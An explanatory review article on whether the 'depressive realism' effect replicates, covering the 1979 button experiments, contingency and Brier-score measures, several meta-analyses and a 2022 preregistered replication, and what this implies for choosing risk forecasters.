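# Depressive realism: whether it replicates, and what it implies for choosing risk forecasters

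## What does depressive realism claim, and how is accuracy measured?

Depressive realism is the hypothesis that depressed people make more accurate judgments than non-depressed people, at least in some tasks. It dates from 1979, when the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published experiments in which students pressed a button and then estimated how much control they had over a green light. The depressed students' estimates were close to accurate, while non-depressed students often overestimated their control. The idea is popularly known as "sadder but wiser", after the paper's subtitle, "Sadder but wiser?"

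If most people have an optimistic bias, meaning a systematic error towards expecting better outcomes than occur, they will underrate the chance of a war, a bank failure or an epidemic. If gloom removes that bias, an organisation that wants unbiased risk estimates should look for gloomy people. A University of California press release, carried in Neuroscience News as *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, describes a manager who hires a depressed person in the hope of getting better judgment. Don Moore, a co-author of the study, thinks that would be a mistake.

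The manager's reasoning conflates three properties of a forecaster: pessimism, lack of bias, and the ability to tell likely dangers from remote ones. Gloomy people have lower expectations, but these are less biased only if other people's are too high and the gloomy people don't err too far in the other direction. An unbiased forecaster can still forecast poorly if they can't tell which dangers are likely. Each property needs a different measurement, and much of the disagreement about depressive realism comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

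### Three versions of the claim

The narrowest version of depressive realism is that depressed people judge more accurately than nondepressed people how much their own actions influence an outcome. The 1979 experiments tested only this version. They examined the illusion of control, which *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* defines as the belief that one can control outcomes that are in fact uncontrollable.

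A wider version covers the self in general, including one's abilities, performance and future. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) describe the theory as saying that depressed people have less optimistic bias about "their control or performance". The philosophical paper *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* likewise applies the effect to some self-evaluations, and adds that its generality and replicability are disputed. This version would cover a student guessing her exam grade or a man estimating his chance of finding work by spring.

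The broadest version of depressive realism claims that depressed people see the world more accurately than others do. In *A First-Rate Madness*, the psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi (2011) writes that depressed people are depressed because "they see reality more clearly than other people do". One of the two psychologists who started this research rejects that version. She told a reporter, in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, that greater accuracy about the world was "too broad and general a statement" of the findings. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, similarly rates the narrow effect on judgments of control as probably real and the popular belief that depressed people see reality more clearly as probably false.

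For someone who forecasts wars or AI accidents, the world version of the claim is the relevant one, and evidence for the control version doesn't automatically support it. One early explanation of the control finding, which *Illusions of causality* summarises, was that non-depressed people have self-serving biases, because feeling in control makes them feel well and protects them from depression. If so, the bias should be strong where the self is at stake and weak for questions like the size of next year's wheat harvest in Ukraine, which matters to very few people's self-esteem. Depressed people's negativity also seems to centre on the self. Wisco's (2009) review reports that they are more pessimistic for themselves than for others.

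The largest recent synthesis points the same way. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 130 articles and found realism more likely in tasks about control and about the self, and distortion more likely in other tasks. However, a press release on that work, Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, reports that people in a low mood were also better at telling liars from truth-tellers in video clips, which is surely a judgment about the world. The researchers attributed that result to the analytical difficulty of the task. The same release reports lower accuracy at reading other people's emotions, so knowing that a task is about the world is probably not enough to predict whether low mood will improve accuracy.

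### Distorted thinking or missing illusions

The 1979 finding conflicted with the leading theory of depression. Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, had held since the 1960s that depressed people think about themselves, the world and the future in a systematically negative way. In his account, they treat one failure as proof of general worthlessness, dismiss their successes as trivial, and mistake kindness for pity. Their low expectations are therefore largely errors, and therapists help by teaching patients to check them against the evidence. Haaga and Beck (1995), in *Perspectives on depressive realism*, granted that the research on control was the "one major exception" to an otherwise successful account. They also reviewed doubts about that research: perhaps only mildly depressed people show the effect, and perhaps laboratory tasks can't establish realism at all.

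Whether people with depressive symptoms judge themselves accurately affects how therapists should treat them. Whitton, Larson and Hauser (2008) studied how such people rate their own social competence. If a patient says he is bad with people, training in social skills makes sense if he is right, but the therapist should work on the belief if he is wrong.

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people tend to think a little too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too good a future. They called these beliefs "positive illusions" and argued that they help people stay happy and motivated. Critics have since questioned how reliably people show such illusions and how much they help. But if Taylor and Brown are right about healthy people, depressed people might see themselves and their prospects more accurately because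 they have lost these illusions.

That goes too far, though, because Beck could be right about depressed people while Taylor and Brown are right about everyone else. Suppose applicants each have a 50% chance of getting a job, and the non-depressed ones put their chance at 60% while the depressed ones put it at 35%. Both groups are biased, in opposite directions, and the depressed group is further from the truth even though it has no positive illusion. If the depressed group had said 45% instead, it would be the more accurate one. A study that shows only that depressed people expect less therefore can't establish which group is more accurate. Researchers also have to know what actually happened, so that they can compare the sizes of the two errors. In one study that did follow events in participants' lives, described in PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, people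 with high depression underestimated how often good things would happen to them and people with low depression overestimated it.

### Who counts as depressed

Many of these studies sort participants by questionnaire, often the Beck Depression Inventory. It has 21 groups of statements about symptoms such as sadness, guilt, and changes in sleep and appetite. In each group, people choose the statement that fits them best, which scores 0 to 3 points, so totals range from 0 to 63. Haaga and Beck describe the realism findings as applying to people who scored 9 or more. This threshold is low, because someone can reach it by choosing the mildest symptom in nine of the groups. Two bad weeks during exams might be enough.

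To make a clinical diagnosis, an interviewer, often working from a fixed set of questions, establishes whether the person has enough symptoms, whether they have lasted long enough (at least two weeks for major depression), whether they interfere with ordinary life, and whether something else could explain them. Psychologists use "dysphoria" for raised symptoms on a questionnaire without a diagnosis, which Whitton and colleagues define as symptom levels that are elevated but subclinical. The depressed students in the 1979 study were dysphoric in this sense.

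The difference between dysphoric students and patients matters because patients' judgments may not simply be a stronger version of the students'. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, patients with major depression consistently gave more negative judgments of control than the comparison group. They looked more accurate when nobody had any control, but mostly because they "applied the wrong heuristic to less accurate information". Cobbs also tested clinically depressed people and found them no more accurate than the other participants. Everyone seemed to judge their control by how often they succeeded in turning on the light. After comparing these results with earlier ones from milder cases, Cobbs suggested that accuracy might be highest among mildly depressed people and lower among those who are either less or more depressed.

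That suggestion comes from comparing separate studies, so it deserves only modest weight, but it fits Yeung and colleagues' later finding that distortion is more likely in severe clinical depression. Hodar Lam, one of those colleagues, warned in the release from Asia Research News that a passing low mood is "fundamentally different from clinical depression". Patients often sleep badly, tire quickly and struggle to concentrate, and any of these could harm their judgment, whatever the content of their thoughts. A headline about "depressed people" could refer to undergraduates with ten points on a questionnaire or to patients in a clinic, so it helps to check which group the researchers tested.

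### Measuring judgments of control

To find out whether people judge their control correctly, an experimenter needs a true value to compare with. The usual one is contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). It is the chance of an outcome after an action minus the chance of the same outcome without the action:

ΔP = P(light on, if pressed) − P(light on, if not pressed)

The table gives invented counts for three sessions of 40 trials each. In every session, the participant presses the button on 20 trials and does not press it on the other 20.

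| Session | Pressed: light on / off | Not pressed: light on / off | Light on overall | ΔP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control, frequent light | 15 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| No control, rare light | 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 | 25% | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Some control | 15 / 5 | 5 / 15 | 50% | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |

The button is equally useless in the two sessions where ΔP is zero. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that people are normally quite sensitive to changes in ΔP, but that they rate a useless button as giving them more control when the light comes on often. The overall frequency of the outcome is called its outcome density, and its influence on these ratings is the outcome density effect. The effect probably arises because someone who presses the button when the light is frequent sees it come on three times out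 of four, which feels like success.

Signed error is the average difference between people's ratings and the true value, keeping the direction of the difference. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, participants had no actual control, so the true value was zero. Those with low scores on the Beck inventory rated their control at 14.90 on average, and those with high scores at 1.16. Because the true value was zero, these ratings are also the signed errors, and both are positive. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

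The signed error can average as little as 1.16 even when individual judgments are inaccurate. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so if half a group rates its control at +30 and the other half at −30, the average is zero although everyone is wrong. A more serious problem for depressive realism is that someone could be so discouraged that they answer "no control" whatever happens. This person would score perfectly in the two sessions with a useless button but have a signed error of −0.5 in the session with some control. An experimenter who used only useless buttons could not tell this person from one who had worked out that the button had no effect, so a fair test of accuracy has to include situations in which people do have control.

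Participants may also interpret the rating scale differently, so one person's "15" may mean the same as another's "hardly any". The mobile-phone researchers therefore also ran a stricter check, comparing ratings under high and low outcome density while holding ΔP constant. If the ratings differ, outcome density has influenced them, however people use the scale.

### Scoring forecasts of events

A forecast about the world is usually a probability, such as a 30% chance that a ceasefire will hold until June. One such forecast can hardly be right or wrong, but a large set of them can be judged on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that occur at different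 rates.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both. For a yes/no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Someone who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%, and should expect a worse one if they exaggerate the danger to be safe.

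Suppose now that events of some kind happen 30% of the time; this is their base rate. One forecaster knows the base rate and nothing else, and always says 30%. When the event happens the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49, and when it doesn't the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The average is

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

A better-informed forecaster correctly splits the same questions into two halves, one in which events happen 10% of the time and one in which they happen 50% of the time, and gives those probabilities. The forecaster's average score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on the low-risk half and 0.25 on the high-risk half, or 0.17 overall. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from resolution, which only the better-informed one has.

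A standard decomposition makes this exact:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the actual frequency of the event in that group, weighted by group size. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's actual frequency and the overall base rate, weighted the same way. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

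| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 10% for one half, 50% for the other | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The resolution of 0.04 arises because each half lies 20 percentage points from the base rate, and 0.2² is 0.04.

Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions, so the scores of people who answered different questions can't be meaningfully compared. If events happen 1% of the time, a person who always says 1% scores about 0.01, which looks much better than 0.17 but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. This is a problem in work on rare disasters. Scales also differ between studies. Some use a form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". For a yes/no question, this exactly doubles the score, so 0.21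 becomes 0.42 and 0.17 becomes 0.34.

Bias worsens a forecaster's score by adding calibration error, but a biased forecaster can still beat an unbiased one. In the example, someone who rated every risk ten points too high, saying 20% and 60%, would score 0.18, still well ahead of an unbiased person who always says 30%. Losing an optimistic bias can improve a forecaster's calibration, but it won't by itself help them distinguish likely disasters from unlikely ones. The button experiments can't show whether depressed people can do this, because a participant who rates one button once has nothing to distinguish.

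## What did the original experiments find?

Alloy and Abramson designed their button experiments to test a theory that predicted depressed people would underestimate their control over events, but the results contradicted this prediction.

### Learned helplessness

The psychologist Martin Seligman and his colleagues had developed this theory, known as learned helplessness, from experiments on dogs. *Motivational Differences Between Depressed and Nondepressed Students in Detecting Noncontingency* (Oster, 1981) describes one that Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They gave one group of dogs 64 electric shocks, which the dogs could stop by pressing a panel near their heads. A second group received the same shocks but could not stop them, and a third received none. A day later, Seligman and Maier put all the dogs in a box where they could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier.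 Of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks, six never escaped in ten trials. They ran about at first, then lay down and whimpered. The dogs that had been able to stop the shocks escaped about as quickly as those that had received none, so the failure to escape was apparently caused by the lack of control rather than the shocks themselves. In 1974 Donald Hiroto got a similar result with college students and unpleasant noises.

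Seligman proposed in 1975 that depressed people, much like the helpless dogs, have come to expect that nothing they do will make a difference, so they stop trying and have trouble noticing when their actions do work. Alloy and Abramson distinguished a strong and a weak version of what this implies. On the strong version, depressed people underestimate their actual control. On the weak version, they only rate it lower than other people do. Suppose a button gives 50% control. If depressed people say 30% and everyone else says 50%, both versions are right. If depressed people say 50% and everyone else says 65%, only the weak version is right.

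Alloy and Abramson also predicted that people who are not depressed might overestimate their influence. If helpless people come to new situations expecting to have no control, healthy people may come to them expecting to have it.

Earlier tests of the theory had been indirect. In some, people did a task of skill and then said how well they expected to do next time. Depressed students changed their expectations less than others after a success or failure, as if the result had been luck. But *Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (Tang, 1987) notes that researchers outside Seligman's circle mostly failed to confirm this. In other tests, people had to escape from a noise. Someone who sat through it might not have realized that escape was possible, or might not have bothered to try. Alloy and Abramson's task used a button, which takes almost no effort to press, so they could measure what people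 perceived without also measuring how hard they tried.

### The task

The original experiments tested 288 undergraduates, half of them dysphoric according to the Beck inventory and a checklist of mood adjectives. Each student worked on only one problem. *Inflated Contingency in Nondepressed Persons* (Cramer, 1991) describes the apparatus as a yellow light, a green light and a black box with a spring-loaded button. In each of 40 trials, spaced about 14 seconds apart on average, the yellow light came on, the student chose whether to press the button, and the green light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards the student rated their control over the green light from 0 to 100.

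The experimenters explained beforehand what complete, intermediate and no control meant. They also told students to try both pressing and not pressing, since someone who always presses never finds out what happens when they don't. Oster reports that the students did both.

### Real control, without money

In Experiment 1, the green light came on 75% of the time when students pressed the button and 50%, 25% or 0% of the time when they didn't, depending on the condition. Their real control (ΔP) was therefore 25%, 50% or 75%. For some students, the experimenters reversed the rates, so the light came on more often when they didn't press.

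The green light came on most often in the condition where students had the least control, so anyone who judged control by counting green lights would have ranked the three conditions backwards. Neither group made this mistake. Oster reports that both groups were highly accurate and that their ratings did not differ, and Tang adds that both did best when they had 50% control.

This result contradicts both versions of the helplessness prediction. It also partly answers the worry that dysphoric students say "no control" whatever happens, because their ratings followed the real degree of control. But it doesn't support depressive realism, since the other students did just as well.

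### No control, with a rare or frequent light

In Experiment 2, pressing the button had no effect on the green light, which came on 25% of the time for some of the 64 students and 75% of the time for the others. When the light was rare, dysphoric and non-dysphoric students both correctly gave low ratings of their control. When it was frequent, the dysphoric students' ratings stayed close to zero. The non-dysphoric students' ratings were higher, which *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* (Msetfi, Murphy and Kornbrot, 2012) describes as consistent with perceiving "a moderate degree of control".

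People usually mean this result when they talk about depressive realism. *The sad truth about depressive realism* even uses the term only for depressed people's apparent ability to avoid being misled by outcome density. Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 and did not find the effect. In reply, Alloy called this experiment the least robust of the four.

### Money won or lost

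In Experiment 3 the button again had no effect on the green light, which came on half the time. Students now won or lost money depending on the light. The non-depressed students overestimated their control when they were winning but not when they were losing. The dysphoric students recognised that they had no control in either case.

According to Tang, the winners' overestimate was larger than the one in Experiment 2, even though the light came on less often (50% of the time rather than 75%). People's illusions of control therefore seem to depend on how much they want the outcome as well as on how often it occurs. But this evidence is only suggestive, because it compares different students in different experiments.

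In Experiment 4 students again won or lost money, but now they had 50% control: the light came on 75% of the time after one choice and 25% of the time after the other. Among those losing money, the non-depressed students *underestimated* their control, and so how much their own choices had contributed to their losses. The dysphoric students gave higher ratings of control than the non-depressed students did, which goes against even the weak version of the helplessness prediction.

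Sources disagree about what happened in the winning condition. Tang writes that the non-depressed students overestimated their control there too. Oster reports a difference between the groups only among the losers, and Alloy and Abramson's abstract mentions overestimates only for buttons that had no effect, so Tang is probably mistaken.

The table puts the nine conditions together. "Accurate" here means close to the real value on average.

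| Condition | Light on after one choice / the other | Real control | Non-depressed students | Dysphoric students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No money | 75% / 50% | 25% | Accurate | Accurate |
| No money | 75% / 25% | 50% | Accurate | Accurate |
| No money | 75% / 0% | 75% | Accurate | Accurate |
| No money, rare light | 25% / 25% | 0 | Accurate | Accurate |
| No money, frequent light | 75% / 75% | 0 | Overestimated | Accurate |
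| Winning money | 50% / 50% | 0 | Overestimated | Accurate |
| Losing money | 50% / 50% | 0 | Accurate | Accurate |
| Winning money | 75% / 25% | 50% | Accurate (Tang: overestimated) | Accurate |
| Losing money | 75% / 25% | 50% | Underestimated | Accurate |

So the groups probably differed in three of the nine conditions. The dysphoric students were more accurate in all three, in one case because they rated their control *higher* than the other students did. A general tendency to give gloomy answers would not produce that pattern.

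### How far to trust the results

Cramer argues that most experiments of this kind were too small. Showing that mood matters only when the light is frequent means comparing the effect of mood when the light is frequent with its effect when the light is infrequent, which Cramer says requires at least 12 people per group. If the 64 students in Experiment 2 were evenly divided by mood and condition, there were 16 in each group, or only eight once men and women are separated. Small groups also weaken the findings of no difference. With 16 people per group, a standard test misses a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) about seven times in ten. The experiments may therefore have missed real differences in some of the six conditions where the groups seemed equal.

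Another objection is that Alloy and Abramson compared the ratings with the wrong standard. In a 1981 critique that Cramer summarises, Schwartz argued that the non-depressed students may have been judging correctly by a different one. Cramer's adviser, Jim Nickels, showed how this could happen. In his example of four trials, pressing and not pressing each have a 50% chance of turning on the light, so ΔP is zero, but this is consistent with two different situations. In one, the light will come on in two trials and stay off in the other two whatever the student does, so the student has no influence. In the other, pressing would turn the light on in two trials and not pressing would turn it on in the other two, so the student's choice determines the outcome every time.

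This ambiguity in the word "control" is real, but it probably doesn't justify the non-depressed students' ratings. They saw only the result of the choice they made on each trial, so they couldn't have told the two cases apart unless the order of the trials had some pattern. The ambiguity also doesn't explain why they rated their control over a useless button higher when they could win money than when they could lose it.

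According to Tang, Alloy and Abramson's explanation was that non-depressed people want to maintain or raise their self-esteem. The non-depressed students had judged control well in Experiment 1, so they could evidently interpret the evidence. They misjudged their control when an outcome was worth taking credit for, or bad enough that they preferred not to be responsible for it. This explanation fits the experiments with money well. It fits the one with the frequent green light less well, because those students had nothing to gain except the light, although they may have counted each one as a small success.

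### How the finding became a saying

The students rated only their own influence over a light during the previous ten minutes or so, and Alloy and Abramson drew a suitably cautious conclusion. They wrote, as quoted by Cramer, that "at times depressed people are 'sadder but wiser' than nondepressed people", and they put a question mark after "sadder but wiser" in the paper's subtitle. Cramer credits the term "depressive realism" to Mischel, also in 1979.

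Rozensky and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern in 1977, in how generously people rewarded themselves for their performance. Lewinsohn and colleagues reported another in 1980, in people's ratings of their social skills. Summaries of the field became bolder. Cramer's thesis, which mostly criticizes the methods of this research, still describes the wider literature as showing that depressed people have "a more realistic and balanced view of their world" than happy people. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* quotes a researcher crediting depressed people with "a remarkable degree of realism in judgments about their personal and social worlds". Basic evidence was still missing in 1987, eight years after the original paper, when Tang pointed out that no study had directly tested how patients with severe depression judge contingency.

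Alloy and Abramson may have encouraged the broader reading themselves. In their 1988 review, which Cramer quotes, they argued that depressive realism "directly challenges the basic postulates of the major cognitive theories of depression". That is a fair inference, since both Beck and Seligman had predicted that depressed people would underestimate their control, and these students had not. But Alloy and Abramson also described depressed people as a group "characterized by less, rather than more, cognitive bias and distortion". That description doesn't mention control, and a reader who saw it on its own could easily take it to be about depressed people's thinking in general. Elsewhere in the review, they discussed the conditions that researchers had varied, including whether anyone else was present, how often the light came on and what was at stake.

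The short version of the finding became much better known than its conditions. Disabled World's *Depressive Realism* reports that the 1979 paper has been cited more than 2,000 times, and *Sadder but Wiser? Maybe Not*, a 2022 news article, reports that lecturers taught the finding to introductory psychology students for decades. The finding had less influence on treatment, as clinicians moved towards cognitive behavioural therapy, which makes most sense if depressed people's thoughts are the inaccurate ones. Alloy said in the 2022 article that later studies had led to "more nuanced, sophisticated conclusions", and that what the public had heard "might not have kept up with that".

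## Did the finding survive meta-analysis and replication?

Attempts to replicate depressive realism have had mixed results. Bujold, Henry and colleagues (2018), in *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs*, list 12 studies that used the original button task and got results like Alloy and Abramson's. They also list ten studies that did not get similar results, five of which used the original task. Yet for decades reviewers treated the finding as one that other laboratories had confirmed. As late as 2015, *Illusions of causality* said that researchers had replicated it under many different conditions.

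Such a tally depends heavily on what counts as a success. A study may test several conditions, find that depressed people did better in only one, and still be counted as a success. In three of the 12 successes, the difference between the groups is close to zero when all the conditions are averaged. A failure may also be weak evidence if the study was too small to detect an effect. Researchers therefore usually combine the evidence in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes and gives more weight to the more precise studies.

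### The first meta-analysis

Michael Moore and David Fresco published the first meta-analysis of depressive realism in 2012. (This is a different Moore from Don Moore, who worked on the 2022 replication.) They found 75 studies with 7,305 participants, from the United States, Canada, England, Spain and Israel. To compare results from different scales, they converted each one to Cohen's d:

d = (average of depressed group − average of non-depressed group) / standard deviation

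The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If depressed people rate their control at 30 on average, others rate theirs at 40, and the standard deviation is 20, d is −0.5. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, ignoring the sign.

The overall effect was tiny, at d = −0.07, where a minus sign favours depressive realism. Men's heights have a standard deviation of around 7 cm, so the equivalent difference in height would be half a centimetre. In a randomly chosen pair of one depressed and one non-depressed person, the depressed person would give the less rosy judgment about 52% of the time.

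Moore and Fresco also compared each group with reality. Both groups were too positive, by 0.29 standard deviations for non-depressed people and 0.14 for depressed people. So the depressed participants were less optimistic than the others, but still not realistic on average. This also fits poorly with Beck's theory, which predicts that depressed people will err in the negative direction.

Subtracting one group's bias from the other's gives 0.15, about twice the overall figure, but this doesn't have to equal the difference between the groups. It would within a single study if both groups had the same standard deviation. Across 75 studies, the two can differ because a study with no objective standard of truth can contribute to the comparison between the groups, but not to an estimate of how far either group is from the truth. The averages may also weight the studies differently.

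Unequal standard deviations can even make one group look less biased when both have the same average error. Suppose both groups overestimate their control by 5 points, but the depressed group's answers are more scattered, with a standard deviation of 20 rather than 15. The depressed group's standardized bias is then 5/20 = 0.25, and the other group's is 5/15 = 0.33. So the figures of 0.14 and 0.29 don't show that depression halves a person's bias.

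The effect was also larger in studies with no objective standard of truth (d = −0.15) than in studies with one (d = −0.03). A study without a standard might compare people's ratings of their own social skills with observers' ratings. If the observers are harsh, a gloomy person's ratings will be closer to theirs, whether or not they are accurate. Depressive realism is a claim about accuracy, so the more relevant figure is −0.03, which is very close to zero.

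Moore and Fresco report in their abstract that realism was more likely in studies that measured depression by questionnaire, but they give d as 0.16 for those studies and −0.04 for studies with structured interviews. Negative values indicate realism in the abstract, so 0.16 would count against it. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, because no weighted average of 0.16 and −0.04 can equal the overall effect of −0.07, while an average of −0.16 and −0.04 can. Even then, the interview studies would need about three-quarters of the weight, which is strange in a field that relies so much on questionnaires. The corrected figure would fit the studies of patients, who showed little sign of realism, but the comparison is weak evidence.

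Effect sizes also varied by task, from −0.09 to 0.14. The −0.09 appears to come from the contingency tasks, since Bujold and colleagues cite an effect of that size for them. So in 2012 the type of experiment that started the field still favoured realism, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### The button experiments on their own

Bujold and colleagues looked only at judgments of contingency. Their 16 studies, published between 1979 and 2015, had 1,167 participants and provided 132 comparisons between depressed and non-depressed people. The average effect was small and favoured realism, with g = 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.26 (Hedges's g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). This is the best support for the narrow version of the hypothesis.

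The individual studies' effects varied widely, from −0.48 to 1.10. Five significantly favoured realism, one significantly favoured the non-depressed group, and ten showed no significant difference. By a standard calculation from these results, chance accounts for only about 30% of the variation, so the studies were probably measuring effects of different sizes. Abramson and Alloy themselves, with a colleague, published the strongest result against realism in 1981, which suggests that they weren't just reporting results that suited them.

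The average effect doesn't depend on any one study. Without the largest effect, which came from only 66 people, it falls to about 0.12. Without the 1979 experiments it is about 0.13, which is the better figure for judging whether other researchers have found it. In both cases, though, the lower end of the confidence interval is almost exactly zero.

It is also unclear what the 0.14 measures. In 62 of the 132 comparisons, the button had no effect, so a group could appear more accurate simply by giving lower ratings. The depressed groups' advantage disappeared when the button gave 75% control or more. Bujold and colleagues also point out that g shows which group was closer to the truth, but not how close either came.

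### Missing studies

Journals have tended to prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up studies that find no effect. If small studies are published mainly when they find a large effect, a meta-analysis of published work will overestimate the average effect.

Bujold and colleagues checked for publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some are missing. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many are missing and adds hypothetical studies to restore the symmetry. In most fields with publication bias, this lowers the average. Here it instead added two studies on the side favouring realism, which raised the average from 0.14 to 0.20.

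That is mildly reassuring, but the method works poorly with 16 studies that differ for other reasons. Bujold and colleagues also deliberately left out unpublished work and had to drop five of the 21 studies they selected, mostly for lack of usable data. As a rough check, seven of the 12 successes on their own list are in the meta-analysis, compared with four of the ten failures. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction that would inflate the average.

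Yeung and colleagues found another possible sign of bias in their 2026 meta-analysis. Depressed people were more often less accurate in studies that didn't acknowledge depressive realism. Researchers who know the hypothesis may reasonably choose tasks in which they expect to see the effect, and they may also be quicker to publish results that fit. We can't tell from this pattern which of these happened, but it suggests that the literature on depressive realism overstates the evidence for it.

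### The largest synthesis

Yeung and colleagues covered 151 samples with 33,043 people, more than four times as many people as Moore and Fresco. According to Asia Research News, they searched for studies published between 1971 and November 2025 and measured accuracy against known outcomes. Averaged over all tasks, depressed people were slightly less accurate than nondepressed people (g = 0.09).

Since the three meta-analyses use plus and minus signs differently, the table gives the direction in words.

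| Meta-analysis | Judgments covered | Participants | Average effect | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore and Fresco (2012) | Many kinds | 7,305 | 0.07 | Realism |
| Bujold and colleagues | Contingency only | 1,167 | 0.14 | Realism |
| Yeung and colleagues | Many kinds | 33,043 | 0.09 | Distortion |

The two broad meta-analyses find opposite effects, but they conflict less than they seem to. Both effects are tiny, and an average over such different tasks depends on which ones researchers happened to study. More button experiments would move the average towards realism, and more tests of reading other people's emotions would move it towards distortion. Moore and Fresco also included studies with no objective standard of truth, where realism had looked strongest.

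The broad averages therefore don't support a general advantage for depressed people, and the newer and larger one counts against it. The advantage in judging control remains, since Yeung and colleagues also found that realism was more likely in those tasks. The university led its press release with the favourable part, under a headline saying that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment. It also wrote that people in a depressive mood understood they had "absolutely no control" over the light, which suggests a much larger effect than the average difference of 0.14 standard deviations.

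### The preregistered replication

If researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked, averaging their results in a meta-analysis won't remove the exaggeration. Dev and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 study by preregistering it, which means recording their plans before they ran it. They tested 134 undergraduates and 246 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online service that pays people to do small tasks.

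The task closely followed the 1979 one, with 40 rounds in which either a lightbulb or a black box appeared. According to Neuroscience News, there were three conditions. In two of them the button did nothing, and the light came on in a quarter of the rounds in one and three-quarters in the other. In the third, participants had some control, and the light came on three-quarters of the time after they pressed the button.

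Dev and colleagues changed the procedure by measuring perceived control during the task as well as afterwards, so that they could compare people's running impressions with their final judgments. They also measured anxiety, which often accompanies depression and might independently affect the sense of control.

Neither sample showed depressive realism. Among the students, symptoms had little relation to perceived control. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the original finding. The researchers suspect that anxiety may explain this, which would fit their overall conclusion that depressive symptoms were unrelated to illusory control. An anxious person might well search harder for a way to influence the light and find patterns that aren't there, but nobody has properly tested that explanation.

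The participants also estimated their own scores on an intelligence test. This checks the wider claim that depressed people judge their own performance more accurately, with the advantage that each estimate can be compared with a real score. Depressive symptoms were not related to overconfidence here either.

A smaller study of memory was similarly inconclusive. In *Metacognition and depressive symptomology*, Haque (2023) asked people to predict how well they would remember what they were learning, and found no statistically significant evidence that those with more depressive symptoms were more realistic or more negative. They did tend to be less underconfident when they judged one item at a time. If that tendency is real, their predictions were more accurate because they were more optimistic than other people's, so the loss of an optimistic bias can't explain their accuracy.

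### Alloy's objections

According to Jordan News, Alloy said that Dev and colleagues' study was not a direct replication of the 1979 study and that "the original findings still hold". Other psychologists viewed the new study more favorably. Brian Nosek, who coordinated a large project to repeat published psychology experiments, called it solid and well designed but added that "no replication is definitive".

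Alloy correctly pointed out that the new study repeated only the second of the four original experiments, in which no money was at stake. Failing to find the effect there is weak evidence about what happens when people can win or lose money. But if money made the effect much stronger, earlier studies should show the difference. Bujold and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when people wanted the outcome and 0.14 when it was neutral, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

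A more serious problem is that the non-depressed participants in the 2022 study showed no illusion of control, so the study couldn't test whether depression protects against it. Alloy called this result unusual. It may reflect a change in the procedure. The researchers repeatedly asked participants how likely the light was to come on if they pressed the button, which may have led them to compare pressing with not pressing and so notice that the button did nothing.

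But repeated questions don't always remove the illusion. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few depressive symptoms rated a useless action five times, and four of the ratings were significantly above zero. They rated control rather than the light's probability, so the comparison isn't perfect. A missing illusion also can't explain the result for the online workers. If people with few symptoms judged the button well and people with many symptoms overrated it, the illusion did occur, but in the group that depressive realism predicts would be more accurate.

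In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and healthy people both did show the illusion, overrating a useless action more when rewards were frequent. The patients had more depressive symptoms, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the healthy group's (p = 0.68). This is weak evidence because the study had only about 54 participants and the disorder itself may change people's sense of control.

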